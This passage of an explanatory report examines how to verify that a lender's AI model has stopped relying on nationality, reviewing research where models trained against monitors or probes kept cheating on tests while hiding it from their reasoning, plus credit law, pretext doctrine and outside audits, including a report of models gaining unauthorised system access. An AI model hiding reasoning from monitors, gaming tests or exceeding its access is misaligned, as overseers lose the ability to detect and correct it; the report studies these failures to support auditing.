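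In one experiment, researchers gave a model questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. They chose the correct answers at random, so the model could score well only by using the hint. When they penalised the model for mentioning the hint in its output, it also mentioned the hint much less often in its reasoning, but kept using it. In another experiment, the only reliable way to submit the right answer was to read it from the file that checked answers. Penalising outputs that discussed the file also made the model's reasoning less open, but the model still nearly always submitted the right answer.

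A third experiment is weaker evidence. The researchers penalised a model for writing out a particular step in a polynomial problem, and the step disappeared from the reasoning too. They later agreed with a reader that this wasn't concealment, because the step itself was the penalised behaviour and the model had stopped doing it.

Drori and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the same model writes both the reasoning and the output, so training it to write safer-looking outputs may affect everything it writes. Second, the output follows from the reasoning, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both.

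Two changes together solved the problem in the file-reading task without losing much reward: using separate models for the reasoning and the output, and stopping the output penalty from reinforcing the reasoning. In the task with hints, these changes preserved the admissions, but the reward fell almost to zero.

An earlier note from the same project, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), reports that on a version of the file-reading task, a 4-billion-parameter model passed 82.6% of the time with the penalty and 93.8% without it. Rohin Shah, one of Kaufmann's co-authors, commented on the note that the cheat needed little or no reasoning and that the task left no honest way to earn the reward. He also suggested that the lower pass rate might mean that models perform worse when they hide their reasons. The researchers replied that in a run four times as long, the reasoning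 discussed the file even less and the pass rate was 87%, so the drop in performance may shrink with more training.

Another commenter expected the effect to be weaker in models that separate reasoning from output more clearly, which small models may not do. Until someone tests this on larger models, the lender would be wise to have one model make the decisions and another write the letters, so that training the letter-writing model can't affect the reasoning behind the decisions.

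### When a probe goes out of date

Probes raise a similar question. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by writing the expected test answers directly into their code. A probe for deception read the models' internal activity, and the researchers penalised responses that it flagged. They divide the possible results into three:

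- an honest model
- a model that writes deceptive text, but whose internal activity no longer triggers the probe (obfuscated activations)
- a model that writes deceptive text of a kind that the probe doesn't flag (obfuscated policy)

The second result came from drift: reinforcement learning changed the models' internal representations with or without a penalty, and the probe became less able to read them. The penalty encouraged only the third result. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that theory predicts this for policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. Roughly, these methods make high-scoring text more likely. A penalty in the score steers the model towards text that the probe rates as innocent, but it doesn't directly change how the probe reads a given text.

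Even if a lender has kept its probe out of training, retraining the model for any reason can make its representations drift, and the old probe may then find nothing. The lender would have to train a new probe on the repaired model. That requires examples of decisions that still depend on nationality, and few remain if the repair mostly worked.

Taufeeque and colleagues also produced honest models by combining a large penalty from the probe with a strong penalty for straying from the original model. The February 2026 abstract says this combination "can" produce honest models, while the later conference version says it does so "reliably". This result is some of the best evidence for Nanda's view that training on internal readings can improve behaviour.

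### The penalty for straying from the original model

Developers often use this second penalty, known as KL regularisation, to stop a model from changing too much in training. For each word the model writes, a common version subtracts the following from the reward:

β × log(new probability ÷ original probability)

The setting β controls the strength of the penalty. If a word has become ten times as likely as it was in the original model, the penalty for writing it is about 2.3β.

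Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that this penalty can also make reasoning less faithful. They gave 32-billion-parameter open models programming problems that the models could almost never solve. They described loopholes in the grading and asked the models not to use them, but the models learned to use them anyway. In three repeats with one model, the reasoning was consistently less likely to match the cheating with the penalty than without it. A second model's reasoning was often unfaithful even without the penalty, and almost always with it.

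The formula suggests that this happens because the model is penalized for writing that it will exploit a loophole, which the original model rarely wrote. If the model can cheat without writing this, it loses no reward by leaving it out. The penalty therefore acts as an unintended reward on the reasoning, and in the terms used by Kaufmann and colleagues, it can conflict with the reward for the output.

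Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Adding a small penalty for unfaithful reasoning fixed the problem, at least according to the model used as the judge. But the models with more faithful reasoning misbehaved more on other tests, so there may be a trade-off. The researchers call the work preliminary.

These results can be reconciled with the *Atlas*, where straying less from the original model helped to produce honesty, because the two projects measured different things. Taufeeque and colleagues measured whether the model cheated, which is close to a reliance rate. The UK researchers took models that had already learned to cheat and measured whether their reasoning revealed it, which is close to a disclosure rate. The same penalty could reduce both rates.

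The conditions also differed, because the UK problems left almost no honest way to earn the reward and the researchers didn't combine the penalty with a probe. A strong penalty may prevent cheating when honest work can also earn the reward, while a weaker one may remove only the admission and leave the cheating in place. Measuring both rates on the same models at several values of β would test this explanation.

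### The same score from very different models

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) gives the clearest warning against trusting a tool that was used in the repair. Zhou and Tao trained Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems adapted from the *Atlas* environment, with a reward that depended on one visible test per problem. They kept two other tests out of training and counted an output as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed at least one of the others.

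Their monitor measured how early the model settled on its answer, since a model that copies the expected result can do so before reasoning. They cut the reasoning off partway, had the model answer four times from that point, and counted how many answers matched its final answer. The score at that point ranged from 0 if none matched to 1 if all four did. One version of the monitor averaged the scores at five points, while the other used only the score a quarter of the way through. The researchers trained three models with each version, penalising early commitment and changing only the random seed.

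| Monitor and run | Median score | Cheated | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points, run 1 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five points, run 2 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five points, run 3 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One point, run 1 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One point, run 2 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One point, run 3 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

A model trained without a monitor had a median score of 1 and cheated 98.4% of the time. All six penalised models had the same median score, although their cheating rates ranged from 9% to 94% of outputs. Average scores were no better a guide to cheating, since with the one-point monitor, the model that cheated in 93% of outputs had a lower average than the two that rarely cheated.

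Before training, each version of the monitor had a roughly 74% chance of ranking a random cheating output above a random honest one, so it gave some information about cheating until the researchers trained against it. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their way of applying the penalty made a score of zero easy to reach. They used a very small β, in a range where the *Atlas* had found that cheating was common. Three runs are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, but they are enough to show that the same score can come from very different models.

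Zhou and Tao also tested a probe, which failed because they had checked it at the end of the model's code, but the training program read it after an extra question and answer. Its score was near zero from the first recorded step, and all three models ended up cheating in at least 95% of outputs. A lender can check for this kind of failure by also running its audit on the old model's decisions. If the tool no longer flags decisions known to depend on nationality, a clean result for the new model is no evidence that its decisions have changed.

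### Making reasoning informative again

Reasoning that has become uninformative may be partly recoverable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for helping to predict the output, without using a monitor. For each problem, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward compares how likely an output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, across all the pieces:

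reward = log(probability after its own reasoning ÷ average probability) ÷ length of the output

Suppose there are two pieces of reasoning, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other piece. The average is 0.5, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.47. If the output were equally likely after both, the reward would be zero. The full method also limits how far the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can change, which discourages the model from giving familiar words a private meaning.

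They tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming problems without alerting a monitor.

| | Cheated | Genuinely correct | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with the limit on change | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways a fix can reduce undetected cheating. In "revelation", the model behaves as before but its reasoning exposes what it is doing. In "replacement", both the reasoning and the behaviour change. With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of outputs to about 17%. If the model had cheated as often as before, better detection alone would have lowered the figure only to 54%, so more than half of the improvement came from changed behaviour.

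The result weakens the claim that training on reasoning necessarily ruins it, although Mowshowitz's rule would still forbid the method. The monitor is still unreliable, since it missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating. An operator who plans to rely on reading a repaired model's reasoning should first measure how informative it is. OpenAI's *Evaluating Chain of Thought Monitorability* provides 13 evaluations across 24 environments for this purpose.

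### Testing the decisions again

In Zhou and Tao's work, only the held-out tests on the code distinguished honest outputs from cheating ones. A lender can do the equivalent by running a counterfactual test on new pairs of applications. If no decision flips in n pairs, the lender can be 95% confident that the true flip rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Lowering that limit from 1% to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs instead of 300.

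The lender also needs to run some applications twice without changing them, because a language model's decision can flip by chance. If the decision flips for 2% of the unchanged applications and 2% of the pairs, the test shows no sign of reliance on nationality.

Comparing approval rates between groups is easier but reveals less about individual decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that a signal based on counterfactual changes was better than a group-level measure at finding which decisions were biased. The study counted a decision as biased if such changes flipped it, which probably favours the counterfactual signal. The researchers also trained the hiring systems themselves and used only two datasets, one unrelated to hiring.

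The audit after the fix should use new applicants and signal nationality in new ways. A lender that repaired its model with pairs that swapped "Canadian" for "American" should also test pairs that differ in place of birth, foreign qualification or passport number. Hase and Potts's method barely helped with cues that argued against an answer, and what a model learned from cues didn't carry over to more general changes to a question. The held-out tests should therefore include cases unlike those used for the repair, such as applications where nationality might count against someone.

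Hase and Potts could also distinguish a change in the explanations from a change in the answers, because their second model predicted the first model's answers both with and without seeing its reasoning. If training improves only the predictions made with the reasoning, the explanations have become more informative. If it improves both equally, the answers have become easier to predict. The improvement came at least partly from the reasoning in six of their eight comparisons, and from the answers in the other two.

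### Using a different kind of tool

If a lender repeats only one type of test, the model may have improved only on that type. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, saw something similar when they ran ten tests for gender bias about occupations on ten leading models. Two of the best-known tests, which use fairly direct questions about stereotypes, detected almost no bias. On one of them, the typical model answered 98% of the time that men and women were equal. The other eight tests all detected bias.

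At least one of the two tests could still detect stereotyping. It began to show differences again when Guey and colleagues added older and smaller models, which did give stereotyped answers. They think developers have mostly trained this behaviour out of leading models. If so, a model can give balanced answers about men and women in general and still treat them differently when it makes decisions or writes text.

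The tests even showed bias in opposite directions. When choosing between candidates, the models mostly favoured women, but their open-ended writing and their guesses about whom a pronoun referred to followed male stereotypes. The tests also ranked the models no more consistently than chance. Each test used only 12 to 40 questions, and at most 12% of the variation in any test's scores came from differences between the models.

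The lender therefore can't compare one tool's score before the repair with another tool's score afterwards. It should run both tools on both versions of the model, and at least one tool should test the model's actual decisions. A second explanation tool would be a poor choice because Viviano and colleagues found little connection between better attribution maps and better predictions on real X-rays.

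### Searching for reasons nobody listed

All these checks start from a feature that someone already suspects. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues looks for others, and needs only the model's responses. It has four main steps:

1. Sort the applications into 10 groups of similar cases, take three from each, and have a language model suggest attributes that might affect the decision. It doesn't see the audited model's responses.
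2. For each attribute, write two versions of an application, one with the attribute made prominent and one with it removed. Discard attributes whose two versions differ in other ways.
3. Compare the decisions on increasingly large samples, and drop attributes that seem unlikely to have a detectable effect.
4. Report an attribute if it shifts decisions in one direction and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

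The search uses McNemar's test to decide whether a shift is real. If b decisions flip in favour of the attribute and c flip against it, the basic form of the statistic is (b − c)² ÷ (b + c). For 60 flips one way and 40 the other, the statistic is 4, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. That is weak evidence when the search tests many attributes, because a few will look significant by luck. With 50 attributes, the method would require a probability below 0.1%, which a split of 70 to 30 would easily meet.

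If 100 decisions flip, 50 in each direction, the statistic is zero even if all 100 depended on the attribute, so a lender should also look at the total number of flips.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied the search to hiring and university admissions as well as loans. It found the preferences for women and Black candidates that Karvonen and Marks had identified by hand, although nobody had suggested them, and some that Karvonen and Marks hadn't looked for. One model favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the advertisement didn't mention languages. Three models favoured loan applicants with better English, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone. Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points.

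Researchers tested the method by instructing a model to favour or disfavour 20 attributes, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases, identified the direction of each correctly, and excluded all 40 open ones as it should. It missed the other six because the model that checks for admissions misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the attribute. In five repeats on one model's loan decisions, the search found a gender bias every time but a preference for better English only four times. A single clean search is therefore limited evidence, especially about small effects. The search also can't find a bias involving an attribute that the language model never suggests.

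A clean result may also mean only that the model mentions its biases in its reasoning. The search found no unmentioned biases in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions, largely because Grok's reasoning discusses demographic details so often that the filters for mentioned attributes removed 87% of those suggested. Arcuschin and colleagues say the underlying biases still exist. A lender checking a repair should turn off these filters, since it needs to know about every improper influence on its decisions, whether or not the model mentions it. It should also run the search on both the old and the repaired model with the same list of attributes. That could reveal whether the model now relies more on some other feature, as Khani and Liang found can happen when one is removed.

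## Who answers for the decision and for those already made

A repair changes only the model's later decisions. If nationality determined 200 of 1,000 decisions by the lender's old model, and half of those were refusals, 100 people are still without a loan because of their nationality. Most of them probably have a letter that gives a financial reason.

The lender has three separate duties: to tell people the real reason for a decision, to reconsider the decision if that reason was bad, and to keep a record that others can use to judge the repair. Most remedies meet only some of them.

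| Remedy | Tells people the real reason | Reconsiders decisions | Leaves a record others can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a false explanation | Yes, if past applicants get the correction too | No, and it may not need to | Only if the lender keeps the original explanation |
| Training the model to admit its reasons | Partly, since admissions often stay in the reasoning | No, but it shows which cases to reopen | Yes, as far as the admissions are accurate |
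| Removing the feature or retraining | No | New cases only | Only if the lender keeps the old model |
| Passing cases to a person | Only if that person explains the outcome | New cases only | Only if that person writes down the reasons |
| Withdrawing the system | No | New cases only, through whatever replaces it | Only if the lender keeps the system for testing |

To find the 100 refusals, the lender has to run counterfactual tests on the old applications with the old model. It can't do that if it deleted the old model when it installed the repaired one. Running only the repaired model on the old refusals is a weaker substitute, because it shows who would get a loan today but not whom the old model refused because of nationality.

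An applicant whose letter gave her expenses as the reason for refusal had no reason to suspect discrimination, so a corrected letter may give her the first chance to contest the decision. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, likewise argue that fairwashing deprives people of the chance to challenge an unfair decision. Correcting old explanations does not by itself change any decision, but it lets 100 people ask for a new one.

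### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, governs what a lender must tell people when it refuses them credit. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a notice of refusal must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days.

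The lender must give the principal reasons for its decision, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered. Writing that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adds that a lender using a scoring system can't leave out a principal factor, such as the age of a car, just because its connection with credit is unclear to the applicant. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor summarises the bureau's guidance on AI as saying that lenders often can't rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms.

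These rules leave the lender with no good letter to send. If national origin was a principal reason, a letter about expenses is inaccurate. If the lender gives the real reason, it admits to breaking the same Act, which, as Compliance Alliance notes, forbids discrimination by national origin. (Regulation B does let lenders consider immigration status, so they can sometimes take citizenship into account.) The rule on reasons applies to the explanation, but to comply with the whole Act, the lender has to change how it decides.

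Regulation B also has a record-keeping rule, which Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* mentions. For consumer credit, the lender must generally keep the application, the information it used to evaluate the application, and the notice for 25 months. An applicant has five years to sue under the Act, so the evidence may be gone before her time to sue runs out. The rule also doesn't expressly mention the model, which is needed to rerun the decision.

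The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the deployer, here the lender, and the provider, the company that supplied the system. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to affected people who ask. It applies to certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers.

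Article 86 applies to the explanation and Article 20 to the system that produces the decisions, but neither reopens a past refusal. The lender may have to explain a fault it can't fix, and the provider, which can fix it, never deals with the applicant. A lender that edits the model itself may count as a provider under the law if the edit is substantial enough.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the main requirements for this kind of high-risk system, including Article 20, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so its effect before then seems uncertain.

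The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals more directly with the decision. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. If a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, they can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

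The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of these decisions. In 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. It said the customer should receive an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and suggested that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual test, so a lender that has audited its model already has much of what it needs to give such an explanation.

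The EU's consumer credit directive, which contains the rule on nationality, also lets a consumer ask for an explanation and for a review of both the assessment and the decision if automated processing plays any part in assessing her creditworthiness (Article 18). But she has to ask, and she may see no point in asking if her letter gives a sensible financial reason.

### A new reason for an old result

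Suppose the lender reopens a refusal and refuses the applicant again, this time because her expenses really exceed her income. She might reasonably wonder whether the lender reconsidered her case or just found a better excuse. US courts have long dealt with this question when reviewing government agencies' decisions.

The leading example is a pair of Supreme Court cases, both called *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* The managers of a utility holding company, including members of the Chenery family, had bought more than 12,000 of its preferred shares while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the reorganisation, refused to let them exchange these shares for stock in the new company as other shareholders could. They would get only what they had paid, plus 4% interest. The SEC hadn't found that they committed fraud, but said it was applying principles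 that courts had already established about the duties of company managers.

In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those principles didn't extend that far. The SEC's lawyers argued that the order was justified anyway, but the Court refused to uphold it on grounds the SEC hadn't relied on when making it. The SEC reconsidered the case and issued the same order. This time it relied on its own experience of reorganisations and on the law it administered, explaining that managers who trade during a reorganisation have a conflict of interest even if they act honestly. In 1947 the Court upheld the order by five votes to two. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, objected that only the explanation had changed.

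The two judgments distinguish defending an old decision from making a new one. In a 2020 case about immigration policy, the Court said that an agency can explain its original reason more fully, or decide again and give new reasons, but can't add new reasons to the old decision. *Chenery* binds federal agencies and not banks, but a lender could sensibly follow the same rule. It can refuse the applicant again because of her expenses if someone with the power to approve the loan has decided the case afresh, but it shouldn't tell her that expenses were the reason for the first refusal.

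Finding a good reason later doesn't undo the wrong in the original decision. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper had dismissed a 62-year-old employee, who sued for age discrimination. It then learned that she had copied confidential documents, for which it would have dismissed her anyway. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the discovery didn't defeat her claim, because the newspaper couldn't have acted on something it didn't know. However, the Court limited what she could recover. Similarly, an applicant whom the lender would have refused anyway may not have lost a loan, but the lender still discriminated against her.

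*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows when a new reason is a pretext. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents and testimony showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court thought the evidence could have supported adding the question, but it found the stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision back. The administration then dropped the question.

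The Court also said that an official may have unstated motives alongside a genuine stated one, so mixed motives alone don't show pretext. In *Commerce*, the stated reason seemed to have played no real part. This distinction isn't clear-cut, because the SEC had also settled on its result before it found the reason the Court upheld. But the SEC openly presented its second explanation as new, and the Court could judge it on its merits.

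A lender's second refusal is easier to check than an official's motives. If the lender approves Canadians with the same $1,090 shortfall, the shortfall isn't the real reason. And if it usually approves 60% of people with similar finances, about 60 of the 100 reopened refusals should become approvals. If it refuses all 100 again, it probably started from its earlier refusals. An outsider can check this only if the lender has kept the records, just as it took documents and testimony to expose the pretext in *Commerce*.

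### One refusal at a time, or all of them together

The individual rights in these laws work best when the person who receives a bad explanation can tell that it is bad. Zhou and Joachims, in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (2022), tested what happens when an organisation explains its own decision and wants to defend itself. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS, a commercial tool, had scored for their risk of reoffending. They set aside 1,235 people as test cases and treated the rest as public data that anyone could use to check an explanation.

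According to each explanation, people who shared certain features with the defendant had reoffended significantly more, or less, often than arrested people overall. An explanation could include up to three of six features, such as the charge and the number of earlier convictions, but never race, sex or age. Six features allow 41 combinations of up to three, so the organisation could try as many as 41 statements about each person. It needed only one that was statistically significant and supported its decision.

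Zhou and Joachims then applied this to four decision systems, one of which sorted people purely by race. To see whether comparing cases would expose it, they took the explanation given to each person, found everyone else it described, and measured how often those people had received the same decision.

| Decision system | Decisions with a usable explanation | Same decision among matching cases, race excluded | Same decision among matching cases, race allowed |
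|---|---|---|---|
| Original COMPAS predictions | 92% | 67% | 69% |
| Sorted by race | 88% | 62% | 92% |
| Always correct | 92% | 67% | 68% |
| Random | 83% | 50% | 50% |

The organisation could defend 88% of the decisions based on race, almost as many as it could for a system that was always right. For 850 people, or 69%, it had a usable explanation whichever way it decided. People who receive such an explanation can learn almost nothing from it about whether the system is fair.

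Pooling the official explanations helped only a little. Matching cases agreed less often under the racist system than under the original one (62% compared with 67%), but nobody would know how low a rate should raise suspicion, because even an honest explanation has to leave things out to be short. Allowing explanations to mention race gave the clearest sign, raising agreement by 31 points for the racist system and by less than 2 for the others. An auditor can run this comparison using the cases and decisions, without any explanation from the organisation.

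The study simulated the recipients and assumed that they would accept any simple, relevant and statistically significant explanation. Its racist system also used only race, so a model that gave nationality a smaller role would produce a much smaller rise. Still, an organisation may not have to search through statistics. In an example from Goethals and colleagues, ten tools looked for changes that would have got a rejected applicant a loan. One found none. The other nine produced explanations that could all be technically correct, but they differed so much that a bank could get any feature into the explanation by choosing the right tool.

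A regulator that relies on individual complaints is likely to miss a discriminatory system, because most of the people the system harms will receive an explanation that gives them nothing to complain about. System-wide audits are much better at finding such systems. But an audit doesn't itself provide a loan to anyone who was wrongly refused one, so individual rights still matter once the audit has shown whose cases to reopen. The sensible order is to audit all the decisions, then write to the people affected.

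US federal agencies are moving away from looking for such patterns. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing claims of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. A model that relies on postcodes could do this. The CFPB has also removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B. Two organisations sued over those changes on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an article from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Deliberate discrimination is still illegal, but a lender whose repaired model discriminates through a proxy now has less reason to expect a federal agency to notice.

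### Outsiders who check the repair

A lender that tests its own repair has a conflict of interest, because it wants the repair to pass. Leading AI companies have the same conflict, and some have begun to let outsiders examine their safety claims. Those claims are much broader than whether a model has stopped using nationality, but the reviewers face a similar difficulty because the company they are checking holds most of the evidence.

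Preparing for an outside review can reveal mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, staff found transcripts that the search had missed. These revealed a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and notified everyone affected. A lender that discovers a bad reason could likewise search its past decisions for similar problems and notify everyone affected.

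In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

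An auditor might likewise agree that a lender's repaired model did little harm last month, but only because it decided few cases. A review is more useful if the reviewer judges the argument separately from the conclusion, as this one did.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The company has since changed its terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal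 AI Tools* (2026).

Better access for reviewers doesn't necessarily let the public see more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. Redwood Research had a similar complaint about the unpublished evidence behind OpenAI's account of its accidental grading.

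Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

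*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so companies could meet the December deadline before anyone has checked a repair.

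Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditors need something definite to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop such methods.

This objection is weaker in the lender's case, because a counterfactual test gives an auditor something definite to measure. An outside auditor would need both versions of the model, the past applications, and the freedom to choose new test cases that the lender hasn't seen. The auditor could then publish the flip rates before and after the repair, and the number of old refusals the lender had reopened and reversed, without revealing how the model works or who the applicants were.
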